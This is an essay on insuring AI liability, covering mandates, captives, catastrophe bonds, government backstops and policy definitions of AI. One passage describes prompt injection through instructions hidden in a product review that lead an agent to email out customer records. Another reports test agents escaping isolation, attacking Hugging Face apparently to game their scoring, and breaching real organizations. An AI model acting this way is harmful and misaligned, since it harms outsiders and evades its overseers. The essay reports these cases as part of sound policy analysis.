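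Some of the money could come from investors instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of catastrophe-bond cover to be licensed. Investors would put up cash in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the cash if a catastrophe defined in the bond occurred. There would be less doubt about whether the money existed, but the bond would have to define the catastrophe precisely.

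### Should a developer be able to insure itself?

Whether a mandate changes anything for the largest firms could depend on how it treats captive insurers. The $50 billion developer described earlier would take a $100 million precaution if its insurer halved a $200 million premium in return. If the developer bought the policy from its own captive, the discount would only move $100 million from one part of the company to another, so the developer would skip the precaution.

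Trout therefore thinks that allowing pure captives would waste most of a mandate's potential. He expects the largest developers to use them if they can, leaving smaller developers to find cover in what remains of the market. He thinks this would weaken competition.

A captive could still pay victims after its parent went bankrupt if regulators made it hold, say, $2 billion that the parent's other creditors couldn't touch. Companies often use captives to satisfy other insurance mandates, such as those for workers' compensation, partly because captives have lower overheads. A law meant only to compensate victims could reasonably allow captives with enough money of their own, but a law meant to make developers more careful would need outsiders to bear some of the loss.

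Reinsurers could be those outsiders. If a captive kept $200 million of a $2 billion risk and reinsured the rest, the reinsurers would have $1.8 billion at stake and a strong reason to inspect the developer. Trout's ban would still exclude this arrangement, because he defines a pure captive by whom it insures. A less restrictive rule that counted only the cover borne by outsiders might achieve the same purpose. But regulators would have to read the reinsurance contracts, because a captive could promise to repay its reinsurers after a loss.

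A mutual also spreads losses beyond the firm that caused them. If five equal developers owned one, a $2 billion loss would cost the responsible developer $400 million and the other four $1.6 billion between them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) suggests that businesses that use AI could also share losses, through captives and risk retention groups (liability insurers owned by their members), in sectors where firms face similar AI risks. Members would pay for routine losses together and buy reinsurance for larger ones.

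The European draft would allow self-insurance through an existing "voluntary corporate insurance fund" if the fund covered the required compensation. Because the caps are €1 million and €2 million, a large technology company could probably meet the requirement without an outside insurer.

### Developer or deployer?

The dishwasher firm could have prevented the flood by checking its chatbot's installation advice, and the developer of the chatbot's model could have prevented it by training the model to admit when it was unsure. Trout cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at lower cost. Deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or when developers know much more about the models than their customers do. This is a good argument for insuring developers against harm caused by autonomous agents, but a much weaker one when a chatbot repeats a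 mistake from the dishwasher firm's own manual.

Insuring only deployers would run into the problem of accumulation, where one fault causes losses under many policies at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers. They argue that developers and deployers both need cover, but advise insurers to exclude losses they can't yet insure, such as those from failures at a model provider. Suppose a faulty model update caused 10,000 firms' chatbots to give the same bad advice, and each caused a $400,000 flood, for a total of $4 billion. Deployers' policies with that exclusion would pay nothing, while a $2 billion policy held by the developer could pay half, if it covered this kind of harm.

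Contracts complicate the choice further because they can limit how much a customer recovers from a developer. Under terms like OpenAI's, a dishwasher firm that had paid the developer $12,000 in the past year could recover at most that amount toward the neighbor's $400,000. The firm or its insurer would bear the other $388,000. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* explains that model providers keep their promises to customers narrow because they will not accept open-ended liability for every deployment. This is understandable, since a developer can't supervise every business that uses its model.

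The neighbor never signed the contract, so a law could let her sue the developer directly. But if the contract required the dishwasher firm to reimburse the developer, the developer's insurer could pay the neighbor and then demand the $400,000 from the firm. The developer's premium would then barely reflect the flood, even though the law had made the developer liable. The Future of Life Institute would prevent this by voiding contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer.

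The European draft would require both companies to be insured. The "frontend operator" is the business that controls and benefits from a system's operation, and the "backend operator" continuously shapes the technology and provides data and essential support. A victim could demand full compensation from either, but a backend operator that also counted as the product's manufacturer would instead be liable under product liability law.

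Suppose a restaurant's delivery robot causes €1 million of injuries, and the software company that runs the robot's navigation has 70 percent of the control over the risk. The victim could collect the whole amount from the restaurant's insurer, which could then recover €700,000 from the software company. This spares the victim a long dispute between the two companies, but they still have to work out how much control each had.

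Trout would do the opposite for catastrophes and make the developer exclusively liable, as nuclear law does with plant operators. Victims could sue only the developer. This would make better use of insurers' limited capacity for such large risks. If victims could sue both a developer and a deployer for the same $2 billion, two insurers might each have to set aside capacity for it, but under exclusive liability only the developer's insurer would. The drawback is that a deployer would owe nothing for a catastrophe, even one it had carelessly helped to cause.

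### An insurer pays only what the law makes its customer owe

Suppose an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of breaking into a hospital network and shutting it down, killing 120 people and causing harm worth $2 billion. Under strict liability, the developer's expected liability would be $2 million a year, and a precaution that halved the risk would save its insurer $1 million a year. If victims had to prove negligence and could do so only half the time, the precaution would save the insurer $500,000 a year, so the insurer would have less reason to ask for it even though the danger to patients would be the same.

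Some lawmakers have considered removing most of this liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Sen. Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be protected if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

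The hospital attack would meet this definition. A developer that had satisfied the conditions would owe the victims nothing, so the required $2 billion policy would pay them nothing, and the precaution would not save the insurer any money. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer strictly liable for much the same event. The choice between these two liability rules matters more than whether the required limit is $1 billion or $2 billion.

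Negligence law also poses a problem for Trout's plan to have a single insurer cover all the frontier developers, because that insurer could reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low. In practice, courts often decide whether a company was careless by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If every developer tests its models poorly, poor testing may not count as negligence. Trout recommends strict liability partly because low standards would then only lead to more claims.

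Trout also thinks developers' liability should be capped. He argued in 2024 that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that a cap far above $200 billion would probably not make developers any more careful. His cap would be much higher than the insurance he now proposes, so if a developer with a $2 billion policy caused $50 billion of harm, it would still owe $48 billion itself.

### Which laws and bills would require insurance?

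The European draft contains a duty to insure, but it is not law. Parliament adopted it on October 20, 2020, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The resolution only asked the European Commission to propose a regulation along these lines.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Connecticut also passed a law this spring creating a pilot program for independent verifiers. Weil reports that a verifier's certification would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. That could slightly reduce what the company's insurer expects to pay.

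Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that two prominent advisers to the Trump administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks, prefer existing liability law to new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. There are also few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay, so an insurer asked to write a $2 billion policy today would have to guess how courts will decide.

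The main American bills would not fill the gap:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would not connect its verifiers to insurance unless Congress adopted the amendment that Weil proposes.
- **SB 3444**, as introduced in Illinois, has no insurance duty and would reduce the liability that insurance could cover.
- **The Future of Life Institute's model bill** would greatly increase frontier developers' liability. Its published summary lists no duty to insure, though developers facing strict liability might want more cover anyway.
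- **Anthropic's draft federal bill** would require safety tests, incident reports and regular reviews by outside evaluators. Baker Botts does not list insurance among its requirements.

Anthropic's draft bill could still affect a future insurance mandate, because it would override some state laws. Baker Botts mentions state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not insurance. If Congress passed the bill, a state might therefore still be able to require insurance, but it might not be able to make developers disclose the information insurers would need to price it.

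## Can insurers pay for the largest losses?

The world's reinsurers have enough money to survive a very large AI loss. They held a record $790 billion of capital at the start of 2026, according to a figure from the broker Aon reported in the insurance newsletter Connected. Another issue reports Aon's estimate that natural catastrophes cost insurers $108 billion in the first half of 2025. Yet insurers offer ordinary businesses at most about $50 million of specialist AI cover, and OpenAI's reported limit is $300 million. Insurers limit cover partly because one fault in a popular model could cause losses under thousands of policies at once.

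### Why a shared model makes insurance expensive

Suppose an insurer sells the dishwasher firm's policy to 1,000 businesses. Each pays $20,000 a year for a $1 million limit, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million loss. (This ignores deductibles and the insurer's expenses.) If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year, costing $10 million. The $20 million it collects is enough for 20 losses, and there will be more than that in fewer than 1 year in 500. Losses are more predictable in a larger pool. The standard deviation of the number of losses is about 31 percent of the average with 1,000 customers, but only 10 percent with 10,000.

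Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run the same model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that costs every business $1 million. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and $1 billion in the other. Its $20 million in premiums for that year would cover only 2 percent of the claims.

To keep its promise, the insurer would need investors to put up the rest of the $1 billion in advance. If they wanted an average return of 10 percent a year, it would have to charge each business $100,000. Those premiums would bring in $100 million. The investors would supply the other $900 million and earn an average of $90 million a year. Each business would pay five times as much to insure the same average loss. Adding customers would increase the capital needed, because 10,000 of them would mean a $10 billion loss.

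Using several models reduces the problem. If the 1,000 businesses were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the chance of at least one failure would rise to almost 3 percent, but each failure would cost only about $333 million. Trout and colleagues note that model providers maintain several families of models and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model gives bad advice that nobody notices.

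Businesses that use different models can still suffer losses from the same cause. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 percent of the computing that AI agents run on. Researchers found one flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce. A court ruling could also increase what thousands of deployers owe. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. Agents might also trigger costly mistakes in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. However, Trout and colleagues add that flaws affecting all agents have so far appeared only in demonstrations, and that rapid updates leave less time for a hidden flaw to cause claims.

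### How AI does on the standard test of insurability

Accumulation is only one of the obstacles. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied those criteria to generative AI in an October 2025 report.

| Criterion | What insurers need | The problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
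| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, with a predictable pattern | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case they can afford | Faulty code or a failure in health care or finance could cause enormous losses |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | Fines, lawsuits and damaged reputations can make incidents expensive |
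| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to learn from | Data are scarce and uses vary widely, though frequency should become sufficient in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who don't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how businesses manage AI |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
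| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Some uses are harmful or discriminatory |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law on what they may cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

The Geneva Association's summary names the maximum loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS counts the milder problems inconsistently, listing five criteria under strain in one passage and six in another. The exact number doesn't matter much, because the Association calls its grading subjective and offers it as a basis for discussion.

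The average loss is hard to estimate because AI losses vary so much. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. However, insurers don't have to cover both under one policy. The Association considers older AI systems, which were built for narrow tasks such as classification, to be fairly insurable. This fits insurers' preference for covering a single tool.

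A mandate would help with one part of the information problem, adverse selection, in which riskier firms are more likely to buy insurance. The Association surveyed 600 business customers and found more demand for AI insurance among those that had already suffered severe AI failures. This can push up premiums until safer firms stop buying. Trout argues that compulsory insurance prevents this because safer firms have to buy too. But a mandate on deployers would also insure more users of the same few models, so it could make accumulation worse.

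### Who would pay for a $30 billion loss?

Suppose one of five equally large frontier developers has an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of shutting down a regional power grid and causing $30 billion of harm. A precaution costing $5 million a year would halve that chance, reducing expected harm by $15 million a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion and has no insurance, it would owe the whole $30 billion for a shutdown, so it would pay for the precaution.

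Several proposals would have others pay part of the loss. The table combines these proposals. It assumes that the private and industry layers are about the size of those for American nuclear plants, and that the catastrophe bond is at the top of its supporters' initial estimate. The last column shows how much the precaution would reduce each payer's expected losses.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Yearly value of the precaution |
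|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The developer's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | $0.5 billion | $0.25 million |
| Industry charge | All five developers, $2.6 billion each | $13 billion | $6.5 million |
| Remainder | The government, if it agrees | $16 billion | $8 million |

The victims would receive the full $30 billion only if the government paid the last $16 billion. The precaution would still be worth $15 million in total, but no single payer would gain all of that. The developer that could take the precaution would save only $1.3 million on its share of the industry charge, plus any discounts from its insurer and investors, so covering more of the loss has given it less reason to prevent the loss.

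#### The nuclear scheme

The industry charge comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. Each reactor's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors pay a charge. Trout and colleagues put the maximum at about $13 billion, or roughly $130 million for each of about 100 reactors. The law raises the charge with inflation, so the current maximum may be higher.

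The operators owe nothing beyond these two layers. If the layers don't cover all the losses, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and decide what further compensation to provide, but it doesn't set aside any money for this.

With only five AI developers, each would have to pay far more than a reactor operator does. An AI disaster could also cause all five developers' share prices to fall just when each needed to raise $2.6 billion.

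Sharing the charge weakens each developer's incentive to be careful, but it also gives developers a reason to watch one another. If one developer took the $5 million precaution, the other four would together save $5.2 million a year, so they would gain by insisting on it. Trout describes how this worked in the nuclear industry. When one utility ignored warnings from the industry's own inspection body, the inspectors took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and its chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. AI developers have no body with comparable power over its members.

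The cap on liability is a separate problem, and Trout's defense of caps doesn't support copying the nuclear cap here. Trout argues that a cap set well above what a company could pay takes away little deterrence, because bankruptcy already limits what the company can lose. But the three private layers add up to $14 billion, far less than the developer with $50 billion could pay. If that developer owed the last $16 billion itself, the precaution would save it $9.3 million a year, and it would pay for the precaution without any pressure from the others.

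CSIS points out that reactors are few, are in known places and are regulated by one federal agency, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This difference matters most for the accumulation problem. A developer's agent that shuts down a power grid is a bit like a reactor accident, because it involves one event and one obvious company to insure. The comparison doesn't hold for a model that gives slightly wrong advice through 10,000 companies' chatbots, and those companies might argue for years about whether the scheme applied.

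#### Shared liability after a bankruptcy

Developers could share only the part of a loss that remains after the responsible developer runs out of money, which Trout and colleagues describe as residual liability. Suppose the developer that caused the $30 billion loss could pay only $10 billion. Its insurer and bond investors would together pay another $1 billion, leaving $19 billion, so the other four developers would each owe $4.75 billion.

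This preserves more of the incentive to be careful than the nuclear charge does, because the responsible developer loses everything it has before anyone else contributes. A developer worth $50 billion would have to pay the remaining $29 billion by itself. Competitors would have a reason to watch the weakest firms in particular, since they might have to pay those firms' debts. But they can't easily inspect a rival's unreleased models, and a careful developer might reasonably object to paying for a reckless one. Established developers might also use the rule as an excuse to keep startups out of the industry.

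#### Catastrophe bonds

A bond can attract money from hedge funds and other investors outside the insurance industry. In the AI Frontiers proposal, a separate company would hold the investors' money, which they could lose in a catastrophe, and the developer would pay them interest each year.

That interest would be high, at 10 to 14 percent a year. It would cover the 2 percent of their money that the proposal assumes investors would lose in an average year, plus an extra return of four to six times that for taking an unfamiliar risk. If five developers each paid $10 million, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still be at most a sixth of the $30 billion loss. Trout and colleagues are less optimistic. They report that catastrophe bonds supply only about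 0.5 percent of cyber cover, and argue that investors would still need someone to do the costly work of assessing the risk.

The high interest rate could strengthen the incentive to be careful. Under AI Frontiers' formula, the developer pays interest of five to seven times the investors' expected loss. The precaution reduces that loss by $250,000 a year, so it could cut the interest by $1.25 million to $1.75 million. But this works only if investors can tell that the developer took the precaution and adjust the rate. AI Frontiers proposes an independent safety index for this purpose, with riskier developers paying a surcharge.

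The bond's payment trigger also affects incentives. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would be faster, though it might not match the harm to victims. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry passed a set amount. This would avoid disputes about which developer was responsible, but AI Frontiers concedes that it could weaken the incentive to be careful, because all developers would share the cost of one developer's failure.

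#### A government backstop

Insurers stopped covering terrorism after the September 11 attacks. Airlines and builders suffered, partly because their loans required insurance they could no longer buy. Congress responded by passing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses from certified terrorist attacks. A newsletter article from AI Frontiers proposes adapting the program to AI.

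Under the Act's 2019 renewal, each insurer must pay a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80 percent of losses above that. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their deductibles owe anything more. The renewal lasts until the end of 2027. In April 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) listed a new Senate bill to extend the program.

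Suppose three insurers each owed $10 billion of the $30 billion AI loss under their policies, and each earned $5 billion a year in relevant premiums. Each would pay a $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the remaining $9 billion, for a total of $2.8 billion. Together the insurers would pay $8.4 billion, and the government would pay the other $21.6 billion. The $100 billion cap would matter only for a much larger loss, such as a $1 trillion catastrophe.

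Because this backstop pays part of what insurers owe, it would help only if they sold much larger policies than they do now. It could also make them less demanding. With the backstop, the precaution would save the three insurers only $4.2 million a year, so they would have no reason to spend $5 million on it. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the terrorism backstop, though the Treasury can recover some of the cost later through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the program a subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

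CSIS prefers a scheme like Price-Anderson, in which the government pays only after the private and industry layers have paid. It suggests that Congress prepare such a scheme now and wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. It also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if it never had to pay. The government would spend no cash in that case, but a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of owing $16 billion is still an expected cost of $16 million a year, which taxpayers would bear without compensation.

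CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute, worth about $1.4 billion, was not settled until January 2024.

Taxpayers might still have to pay even if the government refused to create a backstop. Trout and colleagues argue that the government would probably help after a disaster anyway, and that everyone expects it to. An explicit promise lets the government ask for something in return, such as better security or a fee. The government could also run classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which private evaluators can't do, and give insurers a summary of the results.

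*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers buy this promise from the government at a price that depends on their risk. If the fee reflected the government's expected losses, the $5 million precaution would reduce the fee by $8 million a year. This would restore the incentive that the other layers had weakened, and the developer would pay for the precaution even with its liability capped.

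The government would have to estimate a risk for which there are almost no data. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards people whose answers are more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy. But a developer could save millions in fees by persuading the government that its models were safe, so the rewards for honesty would have to be large.

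Trout would spend the fees on safety research, giving more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that got $4 million from one developer would receive nothing from the fees, but one that got $1 million from each of four developers would receive $12 million from the fees, for a total of $16 million. This rewards developers for funding research that helps all of them.

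### When nobody could pay

Some catastrophes would be too large for any of these layers to cover. Trout accepts that after an uninsurable disaster there might be few people, if any, to hold accountable. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to award or receive damages.

Supporters reply that insurance can still make such disasters less likely. AI Frontiers expects the safety incentives in its bond to reduce the risk of extinction as well as of the catastrophes the bond covers. Weil makes a similar argument about containment and monitoring, which also help against ordinary break-ins.

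The supporters' reply is persuasive only for precautions that insurers would pay for. Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and faces, each year, a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 billion break-in and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Better containment costs $5 million a year and halves both risks. It would save the insurer an average of $11 million a year in claims, so the insurer would want it. Another precaution also costs $5 million a year but halves only the risk of the catastrophe. Because the policy pays at most $2 billion, this precaution would save the insurer just $1 million a year, less than it costs, even though it would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year.

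Courts could narrow this gap by making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. Weil would allow extra punitive damages for this purpose, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends expanding them to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks. If a break-in caused $10 million of harm but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the developer could owe another $1 billion. An insurer that had to pay these damages would care about the second precaution as well.

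The award would depend heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the court put that probability at 1 in 10,000, the extra damages would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Insurers would find such awards hard to price, and Trout and colleagues note that limiting or banning punitive damages would make AI liability easier to insure. A legislature would therefore face a trade-off between large punitive damages and widely available insurance.

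## What exactly does a policy insure: a company, a model or a deployment?

A $2 billion limit doesn't help a victim if the policy doesn't cover the system that caused the harm. A car has a registration number and changes little over a year, so there is rarely any doubt about whether a policy covers it. The dishwasher firm's chatbot has no such number, its parts come from several suppliers, and the firm could change most of them in an afternoon.

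### The parts of a running system

Suppose a customer tells the chatbot that a hose won't fit the tap. The harness, the software around the model, combines this message with the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a few passages from its product manuals. A safety filter checks the message for anything the chatbot shouldn't handle, and the model writes an answer. The answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The firm may have changed the weights slightly by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples such as old customer conversations. A second filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. The chatbot may also book a plumber if the firm has given it the tools and permission to do so.

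The firm could cause a flood without changing the model's weights. It might upload a manual with a misprint, or tell the chatbot to stop recommending plumbers after customers complain about the cost. It might launch the chatbot in a country where taps have a different thread, or let builders use it to plan the plumbing of an apartment block. A full description of the system therefore has to include its users, location and purpose.

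The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company proposed a similar description in comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. For high-risk uses, institutions would record the versions of the model and other components, the prompts, the data sources, and the tools and permissions. They would also record what the system remembers, how it delegates work and when a person must approve its actions.

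An insurer can learn little about several of these parts from a model's name. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. An insurer that had tested Astra only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what it could do with the other one. The scores don't measure accident rates, however, and a more capable system may be more or less dangerous.

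Safeguards also affect a system's risk. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so one may refuse a request for help with hacking that the other would accept. An insurer that identified the two products only by their weights would charge the same premium for both.

An agent's permissions can create a danger that examining its model and filters wouldn't reveal. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combined ability to read private data, read text written by strangers and send messages out. For example, a stranger can hide instructions in a product review and trick the agent into emailing him the customer records. Filters catch about 95 percent of the known tricks, which isn't enough against an attacker who can keep trying. The reliable defense is to remove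 one of the three abilities. Yet the paper found no insurer that publicly said it covers or excludes this combination, and AI policies don't appear to charge for it directly.

### The break-ins of July 2026

The largest developers also run systems they have not yet sold to anyone. From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

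Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach was in April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems.

In both cases the victims were outsiders whom a compulsory scheme would be meant to protect. Whether the developer's insurance would pay them depends partly on how the policy defines what it covers. Insurers and scholars have suggested several very different definitions.

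### Insuring the whole company

Weil would have policies cover developers instead of particular models. Commercial liability policies already work this way, usually covering the customer's operations as a whole for a year. A frontier developer's operations include training and testing, so such a policy could cover the July break-ins even if it didn't list the models involved. It would pay only if the developer was legally liable and the policy didn't exclude hacking.

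Weil compares this to workers' compensation, which pays employees who are injured or fall ill because of their work. Suppose a builder expects to pay $1 million in wages and the insurer charges 3 percent of that, or $30,000. If the builder hires more people and pays $1.2 million, it owes another $6,000 at the end of the year. Someone hired in June is covered from her first day, even though the January estimate didn't include her. An AI insurer could similarly base the initial premium on a developer's plans for the year, adjust it later, and make a fresh assessment only after a major change.

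Payroll is a better guide to workplace injuries than any simple measure is to AI risk. A builder with twice as many workers can expect roughly twice as many falls, but a developer might double its risk by giving one existing model access to the internet. Weil would set premiums using training compute, test results and the scale of deployment, which would take an insurer much more work to assess than payroll.

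A merger can also leave a gap in claims-made cover, as the insurance lawyer David Halbreich explains in the Help Net Security interview *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). Suppose a developer trains an agent carelessly in March, a larger company buys the developer on July 1, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers in September after the new owner ignores a warning. An extension of the developer's old policy may cover later claims about its conduct before July, but such extensions often exclude any claim that also involves conduct after that date. The buyer's new policy may exclude claims that involve earlier conduct. The hospital's claim involves both, so both insurers might refuse to pay. A law could close this gap by requiring one of the two policies to cover such claims.

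It is harder to decide whether a policy on the whole company should cover harm from a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run a copy. That copy is not part of the developer's operations in any ordinary sense, though the decision to publish was. I think the policy should pay if a court holds the developer liable for publishing, because the developer made that decision and the insurer could have charged for it.

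The dishwasher firm's general liability policy already covers its operations as a whole, apart from anything that an AI exclusion removes.

### Listing the model

Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies take the opposite approach and cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The schedule is the part of a policy that lists the insured items, such as each van in a fleet. Covering only a listed model suits the insurer, which can test one system and has a good idea of what it is promising to pay for.

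A policy that covers only listed systems leaves a gap when a firm uses AI it hasn't declared. Suppose a manager at the dishwasher firm asks a free chatbot on her phone to write installation instructions. She emails them to a customer, but they contain a mistake and the customer's kitchen floods. The schedule of the firm's AI policy lists only the chatbot on its website, so that policy pays nothing, and the firm's general liability policy may exclude the claim too. Security specialists call this "shadow AI". *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found several insurers that exclude it and none that advertise cover for it.

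The declared purpose can cause as many disputes over coverage as the declared model. The firm may declare that its chatbot answers questions about installing dishwashers, but sooner or later a customer will ask whether a dishwasher is safe to use after a power surge, and the chatbot will probably answer. The insurer could then reasonably say that it never agreed to cover electrical advice, even though nobody at the firm decided to use the chatbot for that.

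A few policies also exclude "black-box" systems, meaning those the customer can't explain. Bloomberg Law points out that Anthropic itself says developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". An insurer that applied this exclusion strictly might never have to pay for a large language model's mistakes, which are what most buyers want the policy to cover.

A list of released models would have missed Anthropic's internal model. Opus 4.7 was already in public use by June, so it could have been on the list, but its declared purpose would probably have been something like writing software for customers. An insurer could then refuse to pay for a break-in that happened during a security test. The developer could add "all internal testing" to the schedule, but that line would have to cover models that don't exist when the policy starts, so it would in effect insure part of the company's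 operations.

Some policies insure a product wherever customers use it. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs has a policy that covers its agents as customers deploy them. To qualify, it passed a certification that includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Customers use over three million of these agents, and presumably give them different instructions and tools. The tests can show that the product's shared safeguards work, but they can't have covered every version customers have built.

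### Covering anything that counts as AI

A policy can avoid listing systems by covering any loss that involves AI, but it then needs a definition of AI. Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026) quotes the definition that Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB use: "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action". The examples on HSB's website suggest how broad this is. They include a cleaning robot that runs into a shopper, an AI system that sets off a sprinkler and soaks customers' belongings, and a firm that publishes AI-generated images that infringe someone's copyright. The manager's free chatbot would also count, since nobody has to declare it.

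The definition may cover much more than buyers expect. National Law Review's *Defining Artificial Intelligence for Cyber and Data Privacy Insurance* (2025) notes that machine learning includes linear regression, a way of fitting a straight line to data that any spreadsheet can do. If the dishwasher firm forecast demand with a spreadsheet and ordered too few safety valves, it could try to claim that AI had caused the loss.

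Insurers use equally broad definitions to exclude cover. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* reproduces the definition in W.R. Berkley's exclusion, which closely follows the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote for legislators. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the narrower definition in the ISO forms. The table shows which systems would count as AI under four definitions. Whether an insurer pays for a loss also depends on the rest of the policy. The last column is for a program built without machine learning, such as one that sends page 12 of the manual to anyone who writes "leak".

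| Insurer and purpose | Key words | Chatbot | Model that scores job applicants | Fixed-rule program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB, to grant cover | "any statistical model, which produces an output" | Yes | Yes | No |
| ISO, to exclude | "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses" | Yes | Arguable | No |
| W.R. Berkley, to exclude | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
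| Frederick Mutual, to exclude | "anything that uses artificial intelligence" | Yes | Probably | Arguable |

In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, Gale points out that the Frederick Mutual definition is circular and describes oddities in other insurers' filings. Philadelphia Insurance defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces, then withdrew the filing. Cincinnati Financial used the OECD's broad definition but added a phrase about generating synthetic content at the end, which seems to limit the definition to generative AI. Berkley used almost the same phrase but put "including, without limitation" before it, so its exclusion still applies to every other kind of AI. A biased hiring model that isn't generative could therefore fall under Berkley's exclusion but not Cincinnati Financial's.

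This matters most when a firm has two policies meant to fit together. Suppose the dishwasher firm's existing insurance has Berkley's exclusion, and the firm buys a separate policy that covers only generative AI. If a rejected applicant sues over the hiring model, the existing insurance excludes the claim because the model is AI, and the new policy doesn't cover it because the model isn't generative. A mandate could prevent this by requiring insurers to use the same definition of AI in exclusions and in the policies that replace the excluded cover.

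Naming products is clearer, but the names go out of date. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse describes an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group that gives ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples of generative AI. Google renamed Bard in 2024, but the exclusion still works because its list is "not limited to" those tools. That wording also means the names add little.

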